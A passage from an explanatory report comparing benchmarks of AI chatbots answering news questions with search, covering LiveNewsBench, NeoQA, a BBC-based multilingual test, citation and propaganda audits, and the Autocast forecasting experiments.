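| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.1% | 80.7% | 76.5 | 67.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.7% | 79.2% | 72.2 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.7% | 84.8% | 53.0 | 17.9 |

Search narrowed the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring models from 48 points to at most 6.

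The run also shows the effect of contamination. Without search, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly answered 64% of the questions about May 2025 but only 34% of those about December. Its accuracy with search was roughly the same for old and new events, so search added less for older events because the model already remembered more about them. By August 2026, search was already giving one leading model much smaller gains on a benchmark that had been fresh early that year.

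Claude Sonnet 5 scored 78.8% with Anthropic's tool and 79.2% with You.com, so the 42-point gap between Anthropic's tool and outside software did not appear again. Despite the similar averages, the model answered 198 questions correctly with one tool but not the other.

### NeoQA: news that never happened

Glockner and colleagues dealt with contamination more permanently by using invented news. GPT-4o wrote 15 fictional storylines of ten events each, and 1,800 articles about them in different journalistic styles. The researchers checked the names against Wikipedia to avoid well-known real people and organisations. At each step, GPT-4o proposed several incompatible ways to continue the story and the software chose one at random, which made the storyline less likely to copy real events under other names.

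NeoQA has no retriever. The researchers choose which articles the model receives, so they can remove exactly the ones that contain a needed fact. Each question has seven options, one of which is that the articles don't provide the answer. The main score combines accuracy on answerable questions, a, with accuracy on unanswerable ones, u:

score = 2 × a × u / (a + u)

A model that always picks an answer gets u = 0 and therefore scores 0, however well it reads. The table shows the accuracy of four models on questions that combine two facts, and on altered versions that nobody could answer:

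| Model | All facts present | A needed fact missing | False premise | Asks for an unreported detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (small sample) | 88% | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79% | 42% | 39% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 27% | 16% | 22% |
| Phi-3 medium | 80% | 17% | 8% | 6% |

The models read the articles well but rarely noticed when information was missing. They did worst when the articles still contained the answer but no longer connected it to the question. For example, one question asks what the writer whose piece started the hashtag #SourcingScandal had doubted about a certification scheme. One article names the writer as Selvia Renek, and another reports what Renek doubted. Without the first article, nothing links Renek to the hashtag. In 70% to 91% of their errors in such cases, the models gave the original answer as if nothing had changed.

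A person might make the same guess, and it would often be right. Multiple-choice questions also don't let a model answer "probably X" and add that it couldn't confirm who wrote the piece. Even so, the result matches GPT-3's behavior on the weekly quizzes. When a search misses an article, the model tends to guess the missing information without telling the reader.

Accuracy was highest when the models received no irrelevant articles. Most of the drop came with the first 20, and increasing the number to 80 made little further difference. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may handle irrelevant articles better.

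A model can't recall invented news, but it can still guess answers to questions about it. Without any articles and with four options, GPT-4 Turbo scored 24.4% on questions about the time between two events, which is about chance, but 53.6% on questions that combine two facts. Glockner and colleagues found no obvious clues in the wording. They suspect that one language model can somewhat predict text written by another.

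### Which questions gain most

Retrieval helps most with recent facts that nobody could infer from older knowledge. On a LiveNewsBench question about which US agency attacked a Venezuelan dock in 2025, many leading models correctly guessed the CIA without searching, because of its history of covert operations. A death toll or an election result is much harder to guess.

Search can raise accuracy on a topic by a large amount and still leave it well below accuracy on other topics. In Braintrust's run, accuracy rose by 64 points on disasters and accidents and 66 on sport, but reached only 74.6% on disasters and accidents, compared with 88.1% on sport. Match results appear word for word in reports and stay the same, while casualty figures change and differ between sources. Final accuracy was also low on politics and elections, at 75.4%.

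With search, accuracy was about 13 points lower on questions that needed a calculation or a combination of facts than on single-fact questions, and search had raised it by about 5 points less. One such question asked for the sum of the service games that the tennis player Carlos Alcaraz lost on the way to his 2022 US Open title and the sets he played in winning the 2025 title. With one search tool, GPT-5.6 Terra found both numbers, 24 and 22, and answered 46. With another, it found only the 22, counted it twice and answered 44.

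Commercial chatbots also show gains of this size. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), turning off web search raised their error rates by 31 to 46 percentage points.

### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests avoid questions whose answers change quickly. LiveNewsBench excludes questions whose answers may change, and FreshQA excludes those whose answers are likely to change more than once a week. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) can include such questions because it stores a small program with each one instead of an answer. When a test begins, the program converts phrases like "yesterday" or "the past 7 days" into dates, opens the right website and reads the current answer. This method suits prices and league tables better than developing stories, for which no single page has an agreed answer.

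These benchmarks also don't cover breaking news. RealTime QA's questions are up to a week old, and LiveNewsBench draws on articles from as late as 11 days after the event, by which time reporters have corrected many early mistakes. Retrieval may help less in the first hours after an event, when there are few reports and some of them are wrong.

LiveNewsBench also gives no credit to a system for saying it couldn't find the answer. Every question is supposed to have an answer, so declining to answer never scores better than guessing. The stored answers can be wrong too. In Braintrust's run, every system reported that the party Forum for Democracy had gone from three seats to seven in the Dutch parliament, a gain of four, but the stored answer was three.

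Few people ask questions like these. One requires subtracting the number of defendants in the Gisèle Pelicot trial from the number of military personnel who marched in the 2025 Bastille Day parade. This tests whether a system can find two facts and combine them, but a reader is more likely to ask what happened at the trial, and checking for an exact short answer can't measure how well a system explains that.

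## Commercial chatbots tested on the day's news

People usually ask about news soon after it breaks, but LiveNewsBench's questions are about events that are weeks or months old. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested six commercial systems with questions about BBC articles, typically within 24 hours of publication. The best system answered 95.6% of the questions correctly.

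### Six systems, six languages and 14 days

The test ran from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day, the researchers collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services: US and Canada (in English), Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each service has its own journalists, so the articles aren't translations of one English feed. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 five-option questions a day for each service, in that service's language. Over the 14 days, this produced 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers.

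The questions were about specific details. One was what had cut short NASA's first launch rehearsal for the Artemis II Moon mission. The correct answer was a hydrogen leak, and the wrong options included bad weather and an interruption in the flow of helium. Every system used its own company's search tool, but the researchers sent the questions through the companies' interfaces for software developers, so the consumer apps might give different results.

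| System | All questions | US and Canada | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

The top scores are far above the 66.5% that GPT-3 reached with news articles on the weekly quizzes of RealTime QA, although the questions differ. Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions, and Suzgun and colleagues warn against reading much into its lead of less than a point over Grok 4. The test used GPT-5, although OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 two months earlier.

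### What search and the answer options contributed

Excluding GPT-4o mini, the models' accuracy on the US and Canada questions fell from 89–97% to 51–61% when search was turned off. Search helped GPT-5 the least, adding 31 percentage points, and Grok 4 the most, adding 46. Out of 25 questions a day, Grok 4 got an average of 0.8 wrong with search and 12.2 without it. The scores without search are high for same-day news, partly because a random guess is right 20% of the time and partly because many stories add a new detail to a subject already covered in the model's training data.

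Giving chatbots answer options also raises their scores when they can search. On 6 April 2026, the researchers asked a new day's questions both with and without options. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and about 71% without, a drop of 16 to 17 points depending on which of three language models graded the written answers. The lower figure is the better guide for someone who types a question into a chatbot. Accuracy fell by 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, on a smaller set of questions, and by 22 for GPT-4o mini. The systems ranked in the same order with and without options.

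A list of options can also reveal that a system has found the wrong report. One question in Arabic asked how many people the Moroccan authorities had evacuated from the flooded city of Ksar el-Kebir. GPT-5 found reports of 50,000, which was not among the options, and chose 10,000. The BBC's figure was about 180,000. Without the options, GPT-5 would probably have answered "50,000" and linked to two websites that reported it.

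### Why Hindi scores were lower

Average accuracy was 79.3% on the Hindi questions and between 88.9% and 91.3% on the other five sets. All six systems did worst on Hindi.

Without search, GPT-5 scored about 60% on the Hindi questions, no worse than on the English ones. Search raised its score by only 15 points in Hindi, compared with 31 in English. This is the best evidence that search caused the gap between the two languages, because if the cause were a poor understanding of Hindi, the model should also have scored lower in Hindi without search.

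Suzgun and colleagues also point out that the systems cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet for Hindi questions. This is weaker evidence, because English Wikipedia received only 3.1% of those citations, against 2.2% for Aaj Tak, the leading Hindi-language outlet. It was also among the three most cited sites for Arabic, Russian and Turkish questions, on which accuracy was around 90%.

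Part of the gap comes from the choice of stories. BBC Hindi publishes more about local events, transport and education, which the systems did worse on in every language. But Hindi trailed even on education stories alone, so the mix of topics doesn't explain the whole gap. Server location may also contribute. All the queries came from the United States, and search engines adjust their results to the user's location, so the same questions sent from India might have found more Hindi articles.

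### How the wrong answers arose

The systems gave 1,497 wrong answers in total. Three language models sorted each one into a class, and the majority decided. All three chose the same class for only 54.5% of the errors, so these shares are approximate:

| Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Retrieval failure: the search found nothing sufficiently relevant | 38.8% |
| Source divergence: the system used a relevant source with different details | 32.7% |
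| Badly formatted answer | 9.2% |
| The model overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% |
| The model attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
| The model misread the right source | 3.3% |
| The model confused dates or used outdated information | 1.8% |
| The model dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

Retrieval often failed on local stories, where the answer might be a village name or a remark by a minor official. Few pages contain such details, and a search can easily miss all of those pages.

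Source divergence, where a chatbot's source disagrees with the BBC's article, is harder to notice. One Hindi question asked what percentage of the world's merchant seafarers are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but English-language shipping reports give 10% to 12%. GPT-5 answered 10%, accurately reporting the figure from the website it named as its source.

GPT-5's answer was not clearly false. The question didn't mention the BBC or say who counts as a seafarer, and different definitions could produce both figures. In another case, the BBC reported that the television drama *Dawson's Creek* had averaged "about six million viewers". Grok 4 calculated an average of 4.95 million from Wikipedia's figures for each season and chose five million. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can penalise careful answers like this one. Some of the 32.7% therefore reflects disagreement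 between sources, and the chatbots' answers may sometimes have been better.

### Retrieval or reasoning

Retrieval failure and source divergence account for 71.5% of the errors, so Suzgun and colleagues call retrieval the main problem. Hu and colleagues disagree. They used TREK, which reruns failed questions with the right pages supplied, and found that most failures of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro involved mistakes in using the evidence. Neither team tried the other's questions, so the explanations that follow are inferred from the studies' methods.

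The two sets of questions differ. Suzgun and colleagues asked for details from a single article published that day, so the hard part was finding a page that contained them. Many of TREK's 144 questions are about facts that multiple pages report, in older and newer versions. The largest group comes from Seal-Hard, and a search on questions like those is likely to return the right page along with several misleading ones. TREK's questions are all in English, while five of the six BBC services publish in other languages. Retrieval failure was most common in Russian, at 48.8% of errors.

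The systems tested also differ. Judging by their scores, the two weakest systems, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5, gave about 651 and 315 of the 1,497 wrong answers, almost two-thirds of the total. Hu and colleagues diagnosed only two newer models, both set to reason at length. If such models search better, a larger share of their remaining errors will come from how they handle the evidence. That fits one result from the BBC test, where Gemini 3 Pro, one of the stronger systems, overrode the evidence in 21.2% of its errors, compared with less than 10% for each of the others. TREK's Gemini results also don't describe Google's own product. Google's search tool hides its results from researchers, so Hu and colleagues connected Gemini to OpenAI's search instead.

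How failure is defined may matter just as much. One question was about the budget per episode of the Canadian television series *Heated Rivalry*, which the BBC reported as less than C$5 million (US$3.6 million). Claude found two sources with the C$5 million figure and a third that gave $3.6 million. It chose C$3.6 million, apparently mistaking American dollars for Canadian ones. Suzgun and colleagues present this as a failure of retrieval and grounding. It would pass TREK's retrieval test, because the search had returned the correct figure, and researchers using TREK would look for the cause in how Claude used the evidence.

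TREK can also assign two causes to one error, while the BBC test assigned only one. In the seafarers example, TREK would record a search failure if no retrieved page gave 7%. GPT-5 would then answer the question again with the BBC article added to the pages it had found. If it still answered 10%, TREK would record distraction as well.

Hu and colleagues checked the stored answers by hand and removed faulty ones before diagnosing errors. Suzgun and colleagues corrected four questions but scored ambiguous ones as written, and probably counted some of these as source divergence.

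Both conclusions can therefore be correct for the questions they were based on. Better indexing of local news would help when only one article reports the detail in question, but it would do little when the search already returns the answer alongside three plausible alternatives.

### Questions that contain a mistake

Real users misremember names and dates, so the researchers also changed one detail in questions from four days of US and Canada news. They gave four systems 100 of these questions each, with a sixth option such as "insufficient information to answer". The four systems had scored between 88% and 96% on the original questions from those days.

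| System | Flagged or corrected the false detail | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 scored barely above the 17% or so expected from guessing. Claude pointed out the mistake in at least 32 questions that it still answered incorrectly. Its low score is less worrying than GPT-5's because a reader would have seen the warning. Grok chose the right option for at least 11 questions without pointing out the mistake.

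Only some of these errors would mislead a reader badly. One question stated that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name, but the man who had died was his father, the civil rights leader. GPT-5 answered with the son's name, "Jesse Louis Jackson Jr.", and chose the closest option. That answer is reasonable, but it leaves the user believing that a living man is dead. A less serious error, in another question, credited a figure to the wrong think tank. Suzgun and colleagues describe the test as suggestive because it used one method of inserting mistakes and covered only English questions.

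### Whether the citations lead to the right article

A correct answer can still have a bad citation. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reports the Tow Center for Digital Journalism's test of eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot, Gemini and two versions of Grok. The researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers, using only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results. They gave each tool every excerpt and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries.

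The chatbots answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, according to FlowingData's *Testing citation skills and overconfidence of AI chatbots* (2025). Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and eWeek reports a rate of 94% for Grok 3. The chatbots rarely said that they couldn't find an article, and the paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than the free ones. Many of the links didn't work. TechStory reports that 154 of 200 citations from Grok 3 led to error pages.

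Later in 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Suzgun and colleagues attribute a figure of 51% to this audit, but it comes from an earlier study of answers about BBC content.

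Across the six systems in the BBC test, there was no statistically significant relationship between how often a system gave links and how accurate it was. GPT-5 gave at least one link in 97.8% of its responses but came fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro did so in 84.7% and came third.

### Blocking and licensing

A publisher can ask AI companies not to crawl its website through robots.txt, a file on the site that lists which crawlers may read which pages, but crawlers can ignore it. The BBC uses robots.txt to restrict AI crawlers and has threatened Perplexity with legal action for copying its articles.

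These restrictions probably affected which sources the chatbots cited. Every question came from a BBC article, but Grok 4 cited BBC articles in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude and GPT-4o mini in none. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that Grok may comply with such restrictions less. They mention a report by the security company DataDome that one request to Grok to open a page produced 16 visits from 12 internet addresses, none identified as Grok.

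Access to the BBC may have helped Grok. It cited BBC News only about twice a day for the Hindi service, where its accuracy was lowest, and about eight or nine times a day for each of the other five services. But access wasn't essential. Claude scored 90.4% without citing the BBC, so other outlets had evidently reported most of the same facts.

Blocking crawlers doesn't always keep a publisher's work out of the answers. The Tow Center found that several chatbots seemed to ignore robots.txt. According to TechStory, the free version of Perplexity correctly identified all ten excerpts from *National Geographic*, which blocks its crawler and charges readers for access. The test can't show whether Perplexity read the articles themselves or found copies or quotations on other sites.

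Licensing agreements, under which an AI company pays to use a publisher's articles, don't guarantee accurate citations either. The tools sometimes linked to copies on sites such as Yahoo News even when the original publisher had an agreement. But agreements may influence which outlets the tools cite at all. Suzgun and colleagues cite an analysis by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, that found no BBC articles among ChatGPT's sources for answers about UK news. They attribute this to licensing rather than the quality of the journalism.

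When a publisher blocks chatbots, the main drawback for readers is that they may get facts second-hand. A chatbot that can't open the BBC's report may use another outlet's version with a different figure, as in the seafarers example. The publisher also loses credit and visitors.

### False stories about current events

The questions in the BBC test had answers in a reliable article, while NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test based on false stories. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, one asking neutrally whether the event had happened and the other assuming that it had. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access.

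On average, the chatbots clearly rejected the false story in about three-quarters of cases. In June, for example, Russian shelling damaged a historic Ukrainian monastery, and pro-Russian outlets blamed Ukraine. All six chatbots corrected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery.

NPR counted an answer as a success only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. It counted mixed answers as failures. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The chatbot did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

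NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines, this time counting as failures only the answers that didn't challenge the false story at all. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. Although this rule is generous to search engines, the chatbots failed less often. The AI summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo place above their results failed more often than the links did, and Bing's failed to reject the false story in most cases.

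Chatbots did well in the NPR test, whereas GPT-5 accepted most of the altered details in the BBC test. Newer systems may explain some of the difference, but the chatbots in the NPR test could also find more relevant information on the web. NewsGuard had fact-checked all 15 stories, and other outlets had reported on some of the events. In the BBC test, Gemini 3 Flash had invented the errors that day, so nobody had written an article refuting them. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that chatbots make more errors when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, which fits this explanation.

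### Why the error rates can't be compared

| Test | Task | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tow Center, 2025 | Identify an article from an excerpt | Incorrect details of the article | Over 60% |
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | Answer a question about the news | At least one significant problem | 45% |
| BBC questions, 2026 | Choose one of five options | Disagreement with the article | 12% |
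| Foreign propaganda, 2026 | Respond to a false story | No clear and accurate rejection | About 25% |

The 60% and 12% error rates in this table come from different tasks, so they don't show how much chatbots improved in a year. Grok 3 failed 94% of the Tow Center's queries in 2025, which required finding the original web address of an excerpt. Grok 4 failed 5% of the BBC questions in 2026, which required choosing a fact from a list. The newer model may well be better.

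The more claims an answer makes, the more likely it is to contain a significant problem. If an answer makes ten factual claims, each with an independent 5% chance of a significant problem, the chance of at least one problem is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A system could therefore get 95% of individual facts right and still have a failure rate per answer close to the one the broadcasters found.

Results also depend on how a test treats answers that decline to help. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a NewsGuard test in which Chinese chatbots failed to reject pro-China false claims 53% of the time, against 24% for Western ones. Most of the gap arose because the Chinese systems often refused to discuss the subject, so a test that counted only false statements would have shown a much smaller difference. The Tow Center's researchers,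 by contrast, criticised the tools they tested for not declining often enough.

How often a chatbot repeats false claims can depend on the language of the questions. For another NewsGuard test, reported in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) put ten false claims to 11 AI tools. The tools repeated the claims 33% of the time when asked in Mandarin and 24% when asked in English.

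None of these tests used a random sample of the questions people ask. Google made this objection to the propaganda test, calling its queries "rare". A test of known false stories can show how chatbots handle propaganda, but not how often their ordinary news answers are wrong. Comparisons are more reliable between systems that answered the same questions under the same rules, such as the chatbots and search engines in NPR's test.

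## Forecasting from dated news: the Autocast experiments

In the BBC test, a chatbot could usually answer by finding the right page, but no page contains the answer to a forecasting question because the event hasn't happened yet. If someone asked in the summer of 2021 when the border between the United States and Canada would reopen, news articles could provide infection rates, vaccination figures and officials' statements, but not the eventual date of 8 November. Retrieval can only supply evidence, which the model has to use to estimate how likely each outcome is.

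Researchers often test forecasting systems on past events, because waiting for new outcomes can take months or years. They give the system only news from before a chosen date, so that it can't look up the outcome, and compare its forecast with what happened. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, call this retrodiction and built a dataset for it, Autocast, with its own archive of dated news.

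A search engine's date filter doesn't reliably exclude later information, because web pages change after publication. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested Google's filter on 393 past forecasting questions. For 41% of them, at least one page revealed the answer. For example, a search for a 2021 question about North Korean missile launches returned a database from 2017 that its owners had updated until 2023.

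Leakage like this makes a forecaster look much better than it is. El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. On 93 yes-or-no questions, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly and 0.242 with pages that didn't leak. It scored 0.244 without any pages, so the pages that didn't leak hardly helped.

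### ForecastQA, the forerunner

*ForecastQA* (Jin, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) had already turned news into forecasting questions. Paid online workers each read an article from 2019 and wrote questions that would have required a forecast to answer before it appeared. Other workers checked the questions, and the researchers dropped 31% because earlier articles already settled them or gave no basis for an educated guess, which left 10,392. Systems could search a collection of about 510,000 articles, but for each question they could use only those published before the month of its source article.

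The researchers also gave the source article itself to BERT, a small Google language model from 2018. These results show how different forecasting is from lookup, because the model and the questions are the same in every row:

| What the smaller BERT model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question and answer options only | 54.7% |
| Ten earlier articles found with BM25 | 55.4% |
| The later article that reports the outcome | 76.9% |
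| Only the sentence that gives the answer | 84.4% |

Earlier articles raised the score by less than a point, while the article containing the answer raised it by 22 points. With a larger version of BERT, the best system that used earlier articles scored 60.1%, compared with 57.6% without any articles.

Seven graduate students did much better than the models on a sample of the questions, scoring 71.2% with the ten retrieved articles and 79.4% with a date-limited Google search. The first score suggests that the models missed useful evidence in the articles. However, the students took the test after the events had happened. They were told to ignore anything they remembered and to skip a question if they couldn't, and they skipped 28.3% of the questions. Some may still have half-remembered an outcome.

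Zou and colleagues call this human comparison unrealistic because the workers had no forecasting experience. They also object that many of the questions make little sense without the article, such as how many people "the Representative of an internet" will speak to by September 2019. They write that a high percentage of the questions have such faults, but they don't give a figure. BERT's score of 84.4% when given the right sentence suggests that most of the questions at least have an answer that a reader can find.

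### Tournament questions and a dated archive

Autocast takes its 6,707 questions from the public forecasting tournaments Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell. Experienced forecasters wrote the questions, with background and exact rules for deciding the outcome. Some are true-or-false, some are multiple-choice and some are about a number or date. One question was how many vacancies would arise on the US Supreme Court in 2021 (zero), and another was what Vladimir Putin's approval rating would be three months after a possible invasion of Ukraine (83%).

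People in these tournaments can revise their forecasts while a question is open. The platforms combine these into a crowd forecast, usually a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Autocast therefore has a daily record of what informed people thought about each question before anyone knew the outcome.

The news archive comes from Common Crawl. It holds more than 200 GB of articles from 2016 to mid-2022, arranged by publication date.

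The researchers also split the questions by date, putting those that closed or resolved before 11 May 2021 in the training set and later ones in the test set. A random split would have leaked outcomes. For example, a training question about whether President Biden would pass a stimulus bill would reveal the answer to a test question about whether Donald Trump would win the 2020 election.

They also added a negated version of almost every true-or-false question, so that a model couldn't score well by always answering "no". This brought the test set to 1,292 questions: 775 true-or-false, 176 multiple-choice and 341 numerical. The true-or-false part contains only about 390 distinct questions, so its results are less precise than they would be with 775 distinct ones.

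### Ten articles at once or one article a day

Both of Autocast's retrieval models use Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), which encodes each article separately and combines them while writing the answer. For each day a question was open, the system searched that day's news with BM25 and reranked the results with a cross-encoder. It cut each article after 512 tokens.

FiD Static receives the ten highest-scoring articles from the whole period and gives one answer:

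ten best articles, from any day → FiD → answer

FiD Temporal follows the news day by day, a design that Zou and colleagues based partly on Wang and McAllester's work with GPT-2. An already trained FiD Static model turns the best article of each day into a vector. GPT-2 takes in these vectors in order and makes a new forecast after each one:

best article of day 1 → FiD → vector 1 → GPT-2 → forecast for day 1

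best article of day 2 → FiD → vector 2 → GPT-2, which also has vector 1 → forecast for day 2

… and so on until the question closes or resolves

FiD Temporal also learns from the crowd. Its training target for each day is the average of that day's crowd forecast and the final outcome:

target = (crowd forecast + outcome) / 2

The model's training target for each day is the average of the crowd's forecast that day and the final outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For a forecast of 30%, the target is 0.65 if the event happened and 0.15 if it didn't. Zou and colleagues reasoned that the crowd's forecast moves when important news arrives, so it might help the model learn which articles matter, whereas the final outcome alone can't.

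Two comparison models received no articles. The first, T5, is the model FiD is built on and was trained on the same forecasting questions. The second, UnifiedQA, is a general question-answering model that was not trained on Autocast.

### What the articles added

For numerical questions, the researchers measured the average error as a percentage of the range of allowed answers. They then combined the three results into one score:

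score = (true-or-false accuracy + multiple-choice accuracy − numerical error) / 2

For the largest FiD Static model, this gives (65.4 + 35.8 − 19.9) / 2 = 40.6. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and random guessing scores 18.8.

| Model | Weights | True or false | Multiple choice | Numerical error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human crowd | | 92.4% | 81.0% | 8.5% | 82.5 |
| Random guessing | | 50.0% | 22.1% | 34.5% | 18.8 |
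| UnifiedQA, no articles | 2.8 billion | 54.9% | 25.1% | 34.5% | 22.8 |
| T5, no articles | 0.2 billion | 61.3% | 24.0% | 20.5% | 32.4 |
| T5, no articles | 0.8 billion | 60.0% | 29.1% | 21.7% | 33.7 |
| T5, no articles | 2.8 billion | 60.0% | 26.8% | 21.9% | 32.5 |
| FiD Static | 0.2 billion | 62.0% | 29.6% | 24.5% | 33.5 |
| FiD Static | 0.8 billion | 64.1% | 32.4% | 21.8% | 37.4 |
| FiD Static | 2.8 billion | 65.4% | 35.8% | 19.9% | 40.6 |
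| FiD Temporal | 0.6 billion | 62.0% | 33.5% | 23.9% | 35.8 |
| FiD Temporal | 1.5 billion | 63.8% | 32.4% | 21.0% | 37.6 |
| FiD Temporal | 4.3 billion | 62.9% | 36.9% | 19.5% | 40.1 |

Comparing FiD Static with T5 at the same size is the fairest way to measure how much the news helped, since both were trained on the same questions. The articles raised the score by 1.1 points for the smallest model, 3.7 for the middle one and 8.1 for the largest. T5's score without articles hardly changed with size, so a larger model helped only when it had articles to read. Zou and colleagues conclude that larger models learn to extract more from the news.

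The trend is plausible, but it rests on three pairs of models and a small test. The smallest FiD model beat T5 on both kinds of choice question but lost most of that advantage on the numerical ones, where its error was 4 points higher. In *AutoCast++*, Yan, Seraj and colleagues (2023) retrained this model with a method that needs less computation. Its numerical error fell from 24.5% to 22.2%, and its overall gain over T5 doubled to about 2.2 points. The largest model's 9-point gain on multiple-choice questions amounts to about 16 questions.

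Processing the news day by day and using the crowd's forecasts brought no clear gain in accuracy. FiD Temporal averaged 37.8 across its three sizes, compared with 37.2 for FiD Static, but adding GPT-2 also made the Temporal models bigger, and FiD Static had the best single score.

Every model scored far below the crowd. The best one was about 42 points behind, and the articles had narrowed the gap by only 8 points. The models did worst on science and technology, while the crowd did about equally well on all subjects.

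### Why the 93% improvement isn't due to retrieval

Zou and colleagues also report that the retrieval methods improved the average score by 93% over UnifiedQA and by 15% over T5. The 93% figure does not measure the benefit of reading the news.

UnifiedQA averaged 19.5, barely above random guessing. It had neither articles nor practice on forecasting questions. Its developers hadn't trained it to answer numerical questions either, so the researchers assigned it the random-guessing error of 34.5% on those. T5, which also had no articles, averaged 32.9. So 13.4 of the 18.3 points between UnifiedQA and FiD Temporal were gained without news, about half of them on the numerical questions.

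The 15% figure is closer to correct, but it compares T5 with FiD Temporal, which has more weights and was trained on the crowd's forecasts. FiD Static improves on T5 by 4.3 points, or 13%.

### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. To check this, Zou and colleagues sorted the forecasts into groups of 50 and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of forecasts that came true. If a model is 80% sure on average and only 20 of the 50 forecasts (40%) are right, it is off by 40 percentage points.

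The largest FiD Static model had a calibration error of 40%, compared with 17% for FiD Temporal and 8% for the crowd. The crowd's forecasts seem to have made FiD Temporal's probabilities much better calibrated, although they did little to improve its accuracy.

The training target may explain this. Suppose the crowd gives ten events a 30% chance each and three of them happen. The targets are 0.65 for those three and 0.15 for the other seven. They average 0.30, as the outcomes do, but vary only half as much, so they push the model less towards extreme forecasts. This explanation is unproven because FiD Temporal also has a different design and reads different articles. A version trained on outcomes alone would have separated the effect of the target from the effects of those differences.

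A model can also be well calibrated without being accurate. On Autocast's balanced true-or-false questions, a model that always gave a probability of 50% would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts would be useless.

### What cutting the articles could hide

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their design limits article length and time horizon. The first 512 tokens of an article usually contain the main news, but a forecaster may need details from later in the article, such as how earlier votes went or what an expert expects. If so, the experiments underestimate how much news can help.

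Yan and colleagues tested something close to this by having GPT-3.5 summarise each article and giving the summaries to the smallest FiD Static model. They also slightly changed how the model handled numbers. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 29.6% to 42.3%, and true-or-false accuracy from 62.1% to 65.7%. These gains are larger than those from adding articles in the first place.

But the missing text can't explain all of them. In another test, Yan and colleagues left the articles unsummarised and only removed those with low scores for relevance and recency. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 29.3% to 43.0%, about as much as it had with a full rewrite. Irrelevant text may therefore have caused much of the trouble. GPT-3.5 had also trained on text up to September 2021, four months into the test period, so its summaries and relevance ratings could reflect knowledge of a few outcomes.

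### What one article a day could hide

Zou and colleagues write that a forecaster should read and compare several articles daily, but FiD Temporal receives only one per day. On the day of an election or an invasion, it receives a single report out of hundreds and none of the others that might contradict it. On a quiet day, it still receives the best match, which may be unrelated to the question. The model then works from one vector per article, which can easily lose a detail such as a poll figure.

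Yan and colleagues report that Autocast questions stay open for 130 days on average, so FiD Temporal typically reads far more articles than FiD Static's ten. Yet it did no better. Following the news daily may not help, or one compressed article a day may be too little to follow it with, and the experiment doesn't show which.

More articles don't always help either. When Yan and colleagues gave the smallest FiD Static model article summaries, it did slightly better with 30 than with ten, but on multiple-choice questions it did worse with 100 than with ten.

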